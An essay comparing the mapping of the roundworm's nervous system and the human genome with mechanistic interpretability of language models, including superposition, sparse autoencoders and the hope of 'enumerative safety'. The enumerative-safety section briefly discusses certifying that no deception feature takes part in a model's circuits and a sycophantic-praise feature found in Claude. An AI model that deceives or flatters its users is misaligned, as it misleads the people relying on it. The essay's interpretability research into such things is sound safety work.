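# Connectomes and Genome Annotation as Precedents for Mapping Neural Networks

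## What is being compared

A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. A reference genome is an assembled DNA sequence that serves as the standard for a species. Biologists have finished maps of both kinds, some with millions or billions of parts. For the larger ones, machines did most of the work and people corrected the errors. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the computations inside a trained neural network, is also a mapping problem. The network behind a modern chatbot contains billions of numbers that no engineer chose individually. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

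### Neurons, synapses, genomes and genes

A neuron is a cell that carries signals. It receives them on a tree of fine branches, and when the combined input is strong enough, it sends a pulse down a longer fibre towards other cells. A synapse is the contact where one neuron passes its signal to the next, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to send a pulse. A connectome is a map of structure that records which neuron connects to which and, in most recent maps, how many synapses each pair shares. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of ways brain research might make AI safer, pairs connectomes with measurements of neural activity, which show function. A detailed simulation of a brain would draw on both.

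A genome is an organism's complete DNA, a very long molecule whose sequence is written in four chemical letters: A, C, G and T. The human genome has about three billion letters. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell copies to make a working product, usually a protein. Other stretches act as switches that control where in the body and at what age a gene is active. Sequencing means reading the order of the letters. Annotation means marking the parts of a map and noting what each one is or does. Without annotation, a genome sequence doesn't show where each part begins and ends.

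### Weights, activations and features

An artificial neural network is a program that passes numbers through a series of layers. In a language model, the input is text split into words or pieces of words, called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The network's weights are numbers that set how strongly each unit in one layer influences the units in the next. Training determines the weights, which then stay the same whatever text the model processes. The activations are the values in the layers while the model processes a particular text, and they change with every token. Weights are loosely comparable to synapses, and activations to the firing of cells. A unit is also called a neuron, although it is far simpler than a cell.

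It would be convenient if each artificial neuron stood for one recognisable thing. Some do, but many respond strongly to several unrelated things, and researchers call those neurons polysemantic. Interpretability researchers therefore mostly work with features. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activity that stands for something recognisable, such as a city or a legal term. "Direction" has a plain meaning here. If a layer holds 512 activations, its state at any moment is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed recipe of proportions among those 512 numbers. On the simplest view, which Barez and colleagues regard as a useful approximation and not a law, the state *h* is a weighted sum of feature directions:

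*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a direction and each α is the strength of that feature on the text in question.

A layer can store more features than it has neurons by representing them as nearly perpendicular directions, which is called superposition. A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated superposition by training tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features into fewer numbers and then recover the list. With 20 features, 5 dimensions and every feature constantly active, the network kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. When the researchers made each feature rare, the network stored more than five, with some interference between them. The interference does little harm because rare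 features seldom occur together. Many features of language are rare. The paper gives the example that a model may know of several of these researchers, although their names presumably occur less than once in a million tokens.

Nobody has established that superposition occurs in large language models. Barez and colleagues still list it as a hypothesis, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for all its features. If the hypothesis is right, nobody can count a model's parts by counting its neurons.

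A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. The parts are neurons in a brain, but in a language model they can be whole components of the network or single features. The model's connections are the routes by which one part affects another.

### Four stages of a map

All these projects involve the same stages: recording the raw data, dividing it into parts, labelling the parts, and explaining how the parts produce behaviour.

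| Stage | Genome | Connectome | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | The order of the letters | A stack of microscope images | The weights, plus activations logged while the model runs |
| Divide | Where each gene starts and stops | The outline of each cell and the position of its synapses | A list of features |
| Label | What each gene's product does | The type of each cell | A description of what each feature responds to |
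| Explain | How a change in the DNA alters the organism | How a set of neurons turns input into a response | How a set of features produces an output |

The human gene for lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, is an example. Recording yields a string of letters from chromosome 2. Division marks off the stretch that makes up the gene, and labelling attaches the word "lactase". These steps do not explain why some adults can drink milk comfortably and others cannot. In most people the gene becomes much less active after childhood, but many people of northern European descent have a one-letter change that keeps it active. That change is some 14,000 letters away, inside a neighbouring gene, so the explanation depends on a part of the map that the label "lactase" does not cover.

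A connectome helps explain why certain cells in the mouse retina fire when an object moves one way across the eye and stay almost silent when it moves the other way. Electron microscopes record thin slices of the tissue. In the division step, researchers follow each cell's outline from slice to slice. In the labelling step, they identify some of the cells as these direction-selective cells and others as starburst cells, which inhibit them. The resulting wiring diagram shows that a direction-selective cell receives most of its inhibition from starburst branches that point in the direction it ignores. Each branch responds best to motion from the starburst cell's centre outwards, so motion in that direction inhibits the direction-selective cell. Researchers learned what each branch responds to by recording from living cells, and images of dead tissue could not have shown it.

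The language-model example comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023). They ran Pythia-70M, a small public model, over ordinary text and saved 512 activations per token at a chosen layer. They divided these into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the activations using a few features from a large dictionary. To label a feature, they asked GPT-4 to describe it based on passages where it was active, which gave labels such as "legal terms and court case references". To get from labels to an explanation, they picked a feature in the last layer that is active inside brackets and makes a closing bracket more likely. They then switched off features in the previous layer, one at a time, to find which ones fed it, and repeated this for earlier layers to build a small tree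 of features leading to the closing-bracket feature.

The language model's great advantage over the brain is that it is easy to record. Its weights are already stored in a file, complete and exact, so anyone with access to that file doesn't need to record them. Recording activations requires running the model, but researchers can repeat the run at will with a single word or number changed, which biologists cannot do with a brain.

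In at least one respect, dividing a neural network into parts is harder than dividing tissue into cells. A cell ends at its membrane, even if an image shows the membrane badly, but a feature has no equivalent boundary. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature for apostrophes that come before an "s", another for those in words like "we'll" and a third for those in words like "don't". It is not obvious whether these are one part or three. They also varied how sparse the dictionary had to be and saw a smooth trade-off against accuracy, with no setting that stood out. They took this as some evidence that no single correct division exists, but wanted many more experiments before drawing that conclusion.

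### Three tests of an explanation

The last stage needs a standard, because almost any finding about a brain or a network can pass for an explanation. A good explanation should predict how the system responds to new inputs and interventions, guide deliberate changes so that altering a part has the expected result, and be short enough for a person to reason with. Explanations meet some of these criteria but not others more often than one might expect.

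A feature can predict an outcome even if changing the feature would not change the outcome. In 1983 geneticists found a marker on chromosome 4 that affected families tended to pass on together with Huntington's disease. It let them predict who in those families would fall ill, ten years before anyone identified the gene, but altering the marker would have cured nobody. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes the same problem in networks that classify photographs. Some layers contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes but none yet for a dog's head. A researcher who looks for a "dog head" signal in such a layer will still find a very accurate one, because snout, fur and eyes together indicate a dog's head. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the layer contains a dog-head detector.

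Researchers can also change a model's behaviour without being able to predict much about it. In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* that its researchers had found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Claude answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge, and mentioned the bridge in reply to almost anything. This is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour, but researchers can learn little from it about what the feature does at ordinary strength or what else in the model represents the bridge. Barez and colleagues make the same point about refusal. Researchers can push a model towards or away from refusing a request along a single direction, but other structures that also matter to refusal may still be undiscovered. Barez and colleagues also report that such interventions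 often work less well on tasks only slightly different from the one used to develop them. Finding the right mechanism does not guarantee control over it either, because other parts of a network can compensate for a change.

Brevity is the easiest test to pass by itself. Cunningham and colleagues scored each of GPT-4's feature descriptions by having another model predict, from the description alone, how active the feature would be on further passages, and then correlating those predictions with its actual activity. The short description "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, slightly below the 0 expected from a description with no predictive value. An exact copy of the whole network, at the opposite extreme, predicts every response and allows any intervention, but it explains nothing because it is as large and opaque as the original.

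For a large model, brevity may be the hardest test to pass while also passing the others. Elhage and colleagues want networks to be decomposable so that people can reason about them without keeping the whole network in mind, but nobody can keep a list of many millions of pieces in mind either. Olah acknowledges this problem and hopes that the pieces have a larger structure. Features often come in families, such as detectors for the same curve at different angles, and a large database can still be understandable if it is organized. In language models, such structure remains largely unconfirmed.

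### Enumerative safety

A complete map would matter for safety because testing can show only how a model behaved on the inputs somebody tried, not that it will never deceive its users. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues suggested that identifying every feature in the model and going through the list could bring us closer to that guarantee. A claim about all the features would, in a sense, cover all the model's behaviour, including dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Cunningham and colleagues call this hope enumerative safety.

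Elhage and colleagues originally proposed certifying a model through a claim about its circuits, for example that no deception feature takes part in certain specified ones. They did not expect to certify a model by finding that it has no deception feature at all, because a model that knows about the world has to represent deception, if only to follow the plot of a novel. Certification would therefore take more than a list of features. Anthropic's researchers drew the same distinction when they found a feature for sycophantic praise in Claude, noting that its presence meant the model could flatter people, not that it would.

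The hope has had a mixed reception, even from Olah, who helped write the 2022 paper. A year later he called the idea vague and highly speculative, but kept it as a "north star". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, describes it as exciting if possible but probably out of reach of current techniques. It would require accurate interpretations of the parts and confidence that the search had missed none of them. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that finding a full set of features with its methods of the time would take vastly more computing power than training the model had. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that checking every feature makes sense only on a strong view of what features are, and that this view is probably untrue.

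The demand for completeness is also much stricter than in biology. A genome with one per cent missing is still useful to nearly everyone who consults it, but if a safety argument depends on listing all of a network's features, the missing one per cent may contain the one that matters. Cunningham and colleagues measured such a gap. When they replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with a reconstruction from their features, the model's perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, rose from 25 to 40, which shows that the features left out information the model uses.

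Enumerative safety thus depends on completing a parts list for a system nobody designed by hand, and on using that list to explain the system's behaviour. Biologists have already attempted both at scale. Optimists cite the genome and the connectomes as proof that people can complete such a list once machines do most of the work, while sceptics point to how much the finished maps left unexplained.

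## The roundworm: a wiring diagram traced by hand

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a transparent roundworm, about a millimetre long, that lives in soil and rotting plants and eats bacteria. It was the first animal whose nervous system biologists mapped down to the individual synapse, almost entirely by hand. Most of the worms are hermaphrodites that fertilise their own eggs, so the members of a laboratory strain are genetically almost identical. Every hermaphrodite has exactly 302 neurons. Biologists can recognise each neuron from worm to worm and have given each a name, such as AVM or RID.

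The molecular biologist Sydney Brenner chose the worm in the 1960s, at the Medical Research Council's laboratory in Cambridge. He wanted to find out how genes build a nervous system and how a nervous system produces behaviour. According to *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015), a history of the project, Brenner needed an animal that bred quickly, behaved in interesting ways and was small enough to slice up completely. The fruit fly, with some 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. He planned to breed mutant worms that behaved oddly and look for changes in their wiring, so he first had to know the normal wiring.

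### Tracing the wires

The thinnest nerve fibres and their synapses are visible only in very thin slices under an electron microscope. Nichol Thomson, a highly skilled electron microscopist with little formal education, embedded worms in resin and cut them crosswise with a diamond knife into slices about 50 nanometres thick. The team needed every slice of the head, where most of the neurons are, but elsewhere every third slice was usually enough to follow a bundle of fibres.

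Brenner expected to use a computer for the tracing. In 1969 he hired John White, a physics graduate who knew computer graphics, and the laboratory bought a Modular I, a room-sized machine with 64 kilobytes of memory. The group even had to write the machine's operating system. They planned to project the micrographs one by one onto a tablet, trace the outline of each cell, and have the computer stack the outlines into a three-dimensional shape. White earned a doctorate with the system, but it never worked well enough to reconstruct the worm.

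Eileen Southgate, a technician who liked doing puzzles at home, traced the neurons with coloured pens. *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans* (White, Southgate and colleagues, 1986) describes the procedure. The team worked from about 8,000 prints. They gave each fibre in a print an arbitrary label, found the same fibre in the next print, gave it the same label, and continued through the stack. When two labelled fibres turned out to be branches of one cell, they replaced one label with the other. Once a fibre reached a cell body, they knew which neuron it belonged to. They then followed every fibre through all its prints again and listed its synapses. Each synapse should appear on two lists, one for each of its cells, so the team re-examined any that appeared on only one.

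The most common mistakes were human slips, typically swapping two labels along a featureless bundle. Fibres that ran almost parallel to the cut caused the next most, because their membranes looked blurred. Dirt and lost slices caused surprisingly few. A mistake usually showed up as an impossible cell, with either two cell bodies or none. Connectome researchers now call wrongly joining two neurons a merge error, wrongly cutting one neuron into pieces a split error, and correcting either one proofreading. White and colleagues found most of the errors by searching print after print, but they also looked for asymmetries, which were suspect because the worm's left and right sides largely mirror each other.

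The tracing was very accurate. In the 1990s biologists learned to make chosen neurons glow in living worms, which let them compare the neurons' real shapes with the traced ones. Emmons reports that they found only one tracing error.

The manuscript reached the Royal Society in August 1984, fifteen years after White had started, which works out at about 20 neurons a year for the whole team. It described about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons, 2,000 synapses onto muscles and 600 gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly from cell to cell. The paper took up 340 pages, and the journal's editors printed the team's joking title, "The mind of a worm", along the top of them.

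### Gaps, revisions and differences between worms

White and colleagues built the 1986 diagram as a composite, using overlapping runs of slices from several worms. Their hermaphrodite slices missed one stretch of the rear body, so they filled it in from a male, reasoning that the motor neurons there behaved like their counterparts further forward. In a 2011 revision, *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Dmitri Chklovskii and colleagues note that a major gap remained in the ventral cord, the main nerve bundle along the belly. Earlier attempts to complete the diagram had relied on the unjustified assumption that a few traced neurons could stand in for the untraced ones.

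In 2019, Cook and colleagues published the most thorough revision of the map, *Whole-animal connectomes of both Caenorhabditis elegans sexes*. They re-examined the old Cambridge micrographs along with new ones, extended the map to the muscles and the male, and estimated the size of each connection. Emmons and his colleagues had already finished mapping the male tail, which contains most of the male's 80 or so extra neurons, using software that let them mark up Thomson's digitised micrographs with mouse clicks. A person still decided where each fibre went, but a job that had previously taken more than a decade now took two years.

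White and colleagues had already noticed that the nervous system differs from worm to worm. The neuron RID sends its fibre round the left side of the head in one animal and round the right in another, but the fibre runs among equivalent neighbours either way. But in one worm, the motor neuron RMFR lacked the branch that carries all its synapses onto muscle, which must have changed what it did. The researchers attributed this to an error in development and suggested that such errors might explain some differences in behaviour between worms with the same genes. They also found that small, isolated synapses were present in some animals and missing in others, while large ones were always present.

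In *Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation* (2021), Witvliet and colleagues mapped the brains of eight genetically identical worms at ages from hatching to adulthood. Roughly 40 per cent of the connections between pairs of cells were not consistent across individuals, but these were mostly weak and accounted for only about a sixth of all synapses. A diagram compiled from several worms is therefore a good guide to a particular worm's strong connections but not to its weak ones. Researchers who study a language model don't have this problem, because every copy of the model has the same weights.

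### The touch circuit

A roundworm backs away when stroked near the head with an eyebrow hair, and moves forward when stroked near the tail. Biologists know in some detail how this works, and how they found out shows what the wiring diagram could and could not contribute.

In the micrographs, six neurons had long fibres just under the skin, filled with unusually large microtubules, protein tubes that stiffen a cell. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston suspected from this that the neurons were touch sensors, and killed them with a laser focused through a microscope. The worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke. This was a clean test because a worm does not replace neurons killed this way.

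The diagram then showed where the signals could go. Sensors in the front half of the body connect to one set of interneurons, the cells that sit between sensory and motor neurons, and sensors in the rear half connect to another. The two sets lead to different motor neurons. Chalfie predicted that one set of interneurons drives backward movement and the other forward movement, and killing them with the laser confirmed it. Schafer (2014), in *Mechanosensory molecules and circuits in C. elegans*, reviews the circuit as later work refined it:

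| | Touch near the head | Touch near the tail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | AVM and the two ALM cells | The two PLM cells |
| Interneurons the response requires | AVD | PVC |
| Motor neurons | A-type | B-type |
| Movement | Backward | Forward |

The table includes only five of the six suspected sensors. The sixth, PVM, responds to touch on the rear of the body, but worms escape normally without it. PVM looks almost exactly like AVM, so its shape alone would place it in the escape circuit. However, White and colleagues had noted that its synapses go mainly to a different cell, PDE, which hinted that it might not belong there.

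Geneticists used mutants to study how the cells detect touch, which neither the diagram nor the laser could show. They looked for worms that crawled normally but ignored a gentle touch, and traced the fault in some of them to two genes, *mec-4* and *mec-10*. In worms with no working *mec-4*, the PLM cells produce no electrical response to touch. Subtler changes to either gene alter the properties of the current that touch produces. Researchers concluded from this that the two genes' proteins form part of a channel that lets charged atoms into the cell when something presses on the skin. Schafer adds that it was still unclear how the pressure opens the channel.

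Another mutant, with a faulty *unc-4* gene, can move forward but curls up instead of reversing when touched on the head. White traced its neurons and found that the backward motor neurons on the belly side had lost their usual inputs and received connections from the forward interneurons instead, which explains the behaviour. Researchers are still learning about the circuit. *Interlocked transcription factor feedback loops maintain and restore touch sensation*, a 2025 paper, reports that the response to tail touch needs a gene called *cfi-1* to be active in PVC, while worms that lack it only in the motor neurons respond normally.

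This account does well on all three tests of an explanation. It predicts what happens when a given cell dies, makes sense of deliberate or accidental changes in the wiring, and fits in a small table. The conditions were favourable, since the behaviour is a reflex, the path from skin to muscle is only a few cells long, and the output is easy to score.

Most of a worm's behavior is harder to explain. Worms find food, remember the temperature at which they last ate, avoid noxious chemicals and choose between these activities. The neurons in the head that control most of this are so heavily interconnected that, according to Emmons, any neuron can be reached from nearly any other in a few steps. Even the response to nose touch is complicated. Schafer describes several types of nose sensor joined by gap junctions to one hub cell. When all of them are active, as in a head-on collision, they boost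 one another and the worm reverses. When only some are active, the inactive ones drain current from the others, and the worm may only pull its head aside. The gap junctions are in the wiring diagram, but researchers learned what they do by recording from living worms.

### What the wiring predicts about activity

Randi and colleagues tested the relation between wiring and activity directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They engineered worms so that light could switch on a selected neuron and a fluorescent protein brightened when calcium entered a cell, which happens when the cell is active. They then stimulated neurons in the head one at a time and watched the others. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head, counting each direction separately. For each pair they recorded whether the second neuron responded,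 whether its activity rose or fell, by how much, and how quickly.

They then compared the results with the predictions of a model based on the anatomy, and the two differed considerably. One reason is that an electron micrograph doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, and the size of a connection is only a rough guide to its strength.

Another reason is that some signals do not use synapses. Neurons also release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that can drift some distance and act on any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the stimulation in mutants that have trouble releasing neuropeptides, and some responses disappeared. Many of the lost responses were between neurons with no direct connection. Some had taken less than a second, although biologists tend to think of neuropeptides as slow signals that adjust an animal's general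 state. The measured atlas also predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity better than models based on anatomy did.

These measurements have limits, because calcium is an indirect and rather slow sign of electrical activity, and a neuron that fails to respond once may respond when the worm is hungry or moving. But more than one experiment supports the main finding. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023), in *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, cite eight studies since 2016 to support their statement that synaptic wiring poorly predicts how activity in one neuron relates to activity in another.

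White and colleagues anticipated this problem in 1986, warning that peptide signals acting at a distance would not appear in micrographs. They also noted that HSN, a neuron essential for laying eggs, receives hardly any synapses, so the diagram gives little idea of what activates it. They suggested, among other possibilities, that its main inputs are chemicals arriving through the body fluid.

### Was the diagram worth having?

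By 2012 some neuroscientists were proposing connectomes of much larger brains, and people cited the worm when arguing over whether to fund them. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* reported on a debate at Columbia University that year, where the neuroscientist Anthony Movshon said that the diagram had not materially improved anyone's understanding of the worm. He acknowledged that people had built many elegant experiments on it, "but that connectome by itself has not explained anything".

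Worm researchers objected strongly. Cornelia Bargmann, who had studied the animal for more than two decades, said her group looked at the wiring diagrams every time it did an experiment and used them to form hypotheses. Chalfie called the connectome "absolutely critical" to the touch work, because without it nobody would have known which cells were connected. Shawn Xu had used it to find four neurons that respond to light, even though the worm lives in the dark. Xu thought it had helped nearly every study of the worm's nervous system that involved behaviour.

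The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Bargmann and Eve Marder wrote in 2013 that nobody could derive the dynamics of even two neurons from a wiring diagram. Oliver Hobert, another defender of the connectome, compared it to a road map that shows where cars can drive but not where or when they do. Both sides therefore agree with Movshon about what the diagram cannot do "by itself." His broader claim, that the diagram had not materially improved understanding, is hard to reconcile with the work on the touch circuit, where the diagram narrowed the set of neurons worth killing from 302 to a handful.

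Bargmann favoured connectomics but opposed funding a "Manhattan Project" for it, because researchers were not yet good enough at reading the maps. She contrasted this with the Human Genome Project, which began with a known method for sequencing DNA. Her caution has held up fairly well in the worm. Even with updated maps of both sexes, Emmons (2024) writes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many neurons are still unknown. He used the maps to propose functions for some of them, which other researchers can now test. Bargmann described this use of the maps, and it continues almost forty years after the diagram appeared.

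### Attempts to simulate the worm

A working simulation would be a stricter test of how well anyone understands the worm. An essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025), written by someone who works on such a simulation, sets the standard that a worm simulated on a plate should behave as a real one does, react the same way to a poke or a flash of light, and not drift further from reality over time.

Nobody had met this standard when the essay appeared, despite decades of attempts. Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of the worm's crawling in 1991. Two more ambitious projects in the late 1990s never really got started. In 2004 a group at Hiroshima University produced a virtual worm that responded to pokes on the head, but the researchers didn't know how strong the connections are in a real worm, so they used machine learning to find values that gave the right response.

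That shortcut is less informative than it looks because, as Haspel and colleagues explain, many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour. A model that behaves correctly may still have the wrong values for those properties, and could then easily fail when somebody kills a neuron or tries a new stimulus. A simulation with fixed connection strengths also cannot learn, although real worms can.

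OpenWorm, the best-known attempt, grew out of a new year's resolution that the engineer Giovanni Idili posted on Twitter in 2010. Its volunteers set out to build a complete open-source model of the worm, with muscles, a body and surrounding fluid as well as neurons. OpenWorm's *Master Reference List* includes the original study of the touch circuit among the findings the project plans to check its model against. At about the same time David Dalrymple, then at MIT, started a project called Nemaload to collect the missing data from living worms by stimulating their neurons with light. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He left the project in 2012, partly for lack of money. OpenWorm still exists, but Asterisk's essay says that it made no substantial progress towards a scientific simulation of the whole brain in the following decade.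 Haspel and colleagues think OpenWorm took a big step in the right direction, but they agree about what stopped it: "Data was the limiting factor all along."

They propose to collect that data deliberately. They treat every neuron and muscle cell as a function that turns the past activity of its inputs into an output, whether the signals travel through synapses, diffusing chemicals or both. Researchers would stimulate neurons, singly and in combination, while recording the others, fit a function to each cell, and connect the functions to a simulated body. With 302 neurons, there are about 90,000 pairs to stimulate. They estimate that one automated microscope could process about 50,000 worms a year. The finished model would have to predict the effects of stimuli and interventions, including ones not used to build it.

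The plan depends on pooling data from many worms, so individual variation is again a problem. In The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording, who co-wrote the proposal, suggest recording and stimulating a living worm's neurons, then mapping the wiring and molecules of the same animal. With enough such worms, researchers could learn how a cell's structure and molecules determine its behaviour. They could test the resulting model by removing an ion channel from it and comparing its behaviour with that of a worm lacking the corresponding gene.

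The necessary techniques mostly exist. Microscopes can now track calcium throughout the worm's nervous system while researchers control single neurons with light. But Boyden and Kording judge the existing datasets still too small for a whole-worm model, and the wiring, molecular and activity data in them come from different animals.

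## The Human Genome Project: automated sequencing and its falling cost

John Sulston, who had helped find the roundworm's touch sensors, spent much of the 1990s sequencing its genome with another worm biologist, Robert Waterston. Their teams published the worm's roughly 97 million letters in 1998. By then both men were also running large parts of the Human Genome Project, for which the worm was partly practice. This international project began in 1990 and aimed to read the three billion letters of the human genome within 15 years. Machines could do most of the sequencing, which had not been true of tracing the worm's neurons. People prepared the DNA and dealt with whatever the machines and software left unresolved.

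### Reading the letters

No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end. This was the basic difficulty in 1990 and still is, as the review *Beyond the Human Genome Project* (Taylor, Eizenga et al., 2024) explains. Every method therefore breaks the DNA into pieces, reads them and uses a computer to put them back in order.

The public project began with large pieces of DNA, typically 100,000 to 200,000 letters long. Researchers inserted each piece into a bacterium, which copied it whenever the cell divided. They called a piece stored this way a clone. They used known landmarks in the DNA to work out where each clone belonged on the chromosomes and picked a set that overlapped from end to end. Then they broke many copies of each clone at random into much smaller fragments, a step known as shotgun sequencing, and loaded these into the machines.

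The machines used a method that Frederick Sanger published in 1977. An enzyme copies the fragment letter by letter, in a solution that contains a few altered letters. An altered letter stops the copying and carries a dye, with a different colour for each of A, C, G and T. This produces partial copies of every length, each with a colour that identifies its last letter. An electric field then pulls the copies through a thin tube. Shorter copies travel faster, so a detector at the far end records the colours in the same order as the letters. One run gives a "read" of 500 to 600 letters. On older machines, technicians had to pour slabs of gel and load the samples by hand, but the machines of the late 1990s automated most of this work.

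Software then looked for reads that overlap. Three very short reads show the principle:

TTGACCGA
CCGATTAG
TTAGGCAT

The first read ends with CCGA, which begins the second, and the second ends with TTAG, which begins the third. Joined at these overlaps, they give TTGACCGATTAGGCAT. Because fragments break at random places, some letters appear in many reads and others in none. If reads cover each letter *c* times on average, the chance of missing a particular letter is about e^(−c), or 37 per cent at one-fold coverage and 0.25 per cent at six-fold. In a genome of three billion letters, six-fold coverage still leaves more than seven million unread.

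Repeats are a worse problem, and more coverage doesn't solve it. Taylor and colleagues compare assembly to a jigsaw puzzle in which the repeats are the blue sky. If the same stretch occurs in two places and is longer than a read, a read from inside it fits equally well in both. The software then has to stop or risk joining two parts of the genome that don't belong together.

### Finishing

Assembly left continuous stretches of sequence with gaps and doubtful passages between them, which skilled staff called finishers worked to resolve. A finisher looked at the reads around a gap, tried to work out why it was there and chose a remedy. Often the finisher made a short piece of DNA that matched the edge of the gap, so that the enzyme would start copying there and the next read would extend into the gap. If that failed, the finisher could change the chemistry or look for another clone that covered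 the same place. Some of the routine decisions were later automated, but the methods varied between centres and changed over time.

The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) estimates that the draft sequence cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. The project's scientists judged in 2004 that finishing had taken about as much time and money as the draft. By either estimate, at least a third of the total cost went on getting from roughly 90 per cent of the targeted DNA to 99 per cent.

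The extra accuracy mattered for studying genes. The project compared its 2004 catalogue of gene transcripts, the working copies that cells make from genes, with the old draft and found that the draft had at least one error in 58 per cent of them. Some had pieces missing or in the wrong order.

### Celera's shortcut

Celera Genomics, which Craig Venter led from 1998, did not map clones first. It used whole-genome shotgun sequencing, which breaks up the entire genome at once and relies on software to assemble the pieces. In *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), Venter and colleagues report 27 million reads from the DNA of five people, produced over nine months. The reads totalled 14.8 billion letters, or about five-fold coverage. According to Weitzman's *The Celera paper*, the company had 300 automatic sequencers producing 175,000 reads a day.

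To get past repeats, Celera read both ends of fragments known to be about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 letters long. Two reads about 10,000 letters apart can connect the sequence on either side of a repeat, even if no single read crosses it. The public project needed this less because it assembled one clone at a time, and a repeat causes no confusion within a clone if its other copies are on different chromosomes.

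Celera also used the public project's data, which anyone could download. It cut the public sequence into 550-letter segments and added them to its own reads. Company officials said this saved time and about $60 million, and that the original plan would have worked without the public data. Eric Lander, a leader of the public project, disagreed, saying "It didn't work" in a remark reprinted in California Healthline's *Human Genome Rivalry Stirs Among Public, Private Teams*.

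The technical dispute was about how much the segments contributed. Venter's team counted them as 2.9-fold coverage of the regions the public project had sequenced. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, objected that segments cut from an assembled sequence, with regular overlaps, preserve the order somebody else has already worked out, so Celera's paper was not a real test of its method. The Sanger Institute's *Comparison of draft human sequence versions from the public and private domain* counts the reads behind the public data, which makes the public contribution 7.5-fold, more than Celera's own 5.1-fold.

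These critics were all on one side of the race, but the Sanger Institute's comparison shows that by 2001 machines could produce DNA sequence faster than anyone could assemble it. The combined raw data for Celera's whole-genome assembly covered 99.9 per cent of the genome, but the software assembled only 88 per cent.

Competition from Celera also hurried the public project, which produced its draft in 15 months, from April 1999 to June 2000. Celera was right that sequencing would move towards the whole-genome shotgun method, although its own results may not have proved that the method could produce a human genome unaided. Nurk, Koren and colleagues (2022) note in *The complete sequence of a human genome* that most modern projects use it.

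### Three completions

In February 2001 both teams published drafts covering about 90 per cent of the genome. The public draft had nearly 150,000 gaps, and in many places nobody knew the order or orientation of the pieces.

The public project declared the genome complete in April 2003. Its standard allowed at most one error in 10,000 letters and required the sequence to cover at least 95 per cent of the euchromatin, the loosely packed DNA that contains most genes. Gaps could remain only where no available technique could close them. The version its scientists described the following year exceeded this standard. It covered 99 per cent of the euchromatin, with one error in about 100,000 letters and 341 gaps.

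But the project had never tried to sequence the heterochromatin, the tightly packed, highly repetitive DNA found at the narrow waist of each chromosome and elsewhere. The 2004 sequence covered about 93 per cent of the whole genome. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* fact sheet now says "over 90%", and adds that this was as close to complete as the technology of the time allowed.

Progress after that was slow. Cole, McCann and colleagues (2008), in *Finishing the finished human chromosome 22 sequence*, combined several techniques to close eight of the 11 gaps in one small chromosome, adding about a million letters. The project's scientists had written in 2004 that more sequencing with the same methods would not finish the genome. Their ideas for what might help included much longer reads and DNA from a source with only one version of each chromosome.

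Nurk and colleagues published the first gapless human sequence in March 2022. They used cells from a hydatidiform mole, an abnormal pregnancy in which the mother's chromosomes are lost and the father's are doubled. In ordinary cells, two nearly identical stretches of DNA may be copies of a repeat or the mother's and father's versions of the same place. In these cells, they are almost certainly copies of a repeat. The team used one machine that produced reads about 20,000 letters long with 99.9 per cent accuracy, and another that produced reads of more than 100,000 letters with more errors. They could use the accurate reads to tell similar repeats apart and the longer reads to span them.

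The new sequence filled in the last 8 per cent of the genome, nearly 200 million letters, with about one error in ten million. The software represented the genome as a network of overlapping stretches, but the researchers still had to untangle most of the ambiguous parts by hand. They then corrected four large errors and 993 small ones in the resulting draft.

The cells used for this genome had no Y chromosome, so the team added one from another donor in 2023. In three long arrays of almost identical genes, the team could not establish the order of the copies even with the longest reads, so the published order is partly a model.

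### What it cost

The United States expected to spend $3 billion on the project. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project FAQ* puts the actual figure at about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, and the work finished more than two years early. This total also covers maps, new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics, and it excludes other countries' contributions, so the average of nearly a dollar a letter is a misleading measure of what sequencing cost. NHGRI estimates that the first human sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion.

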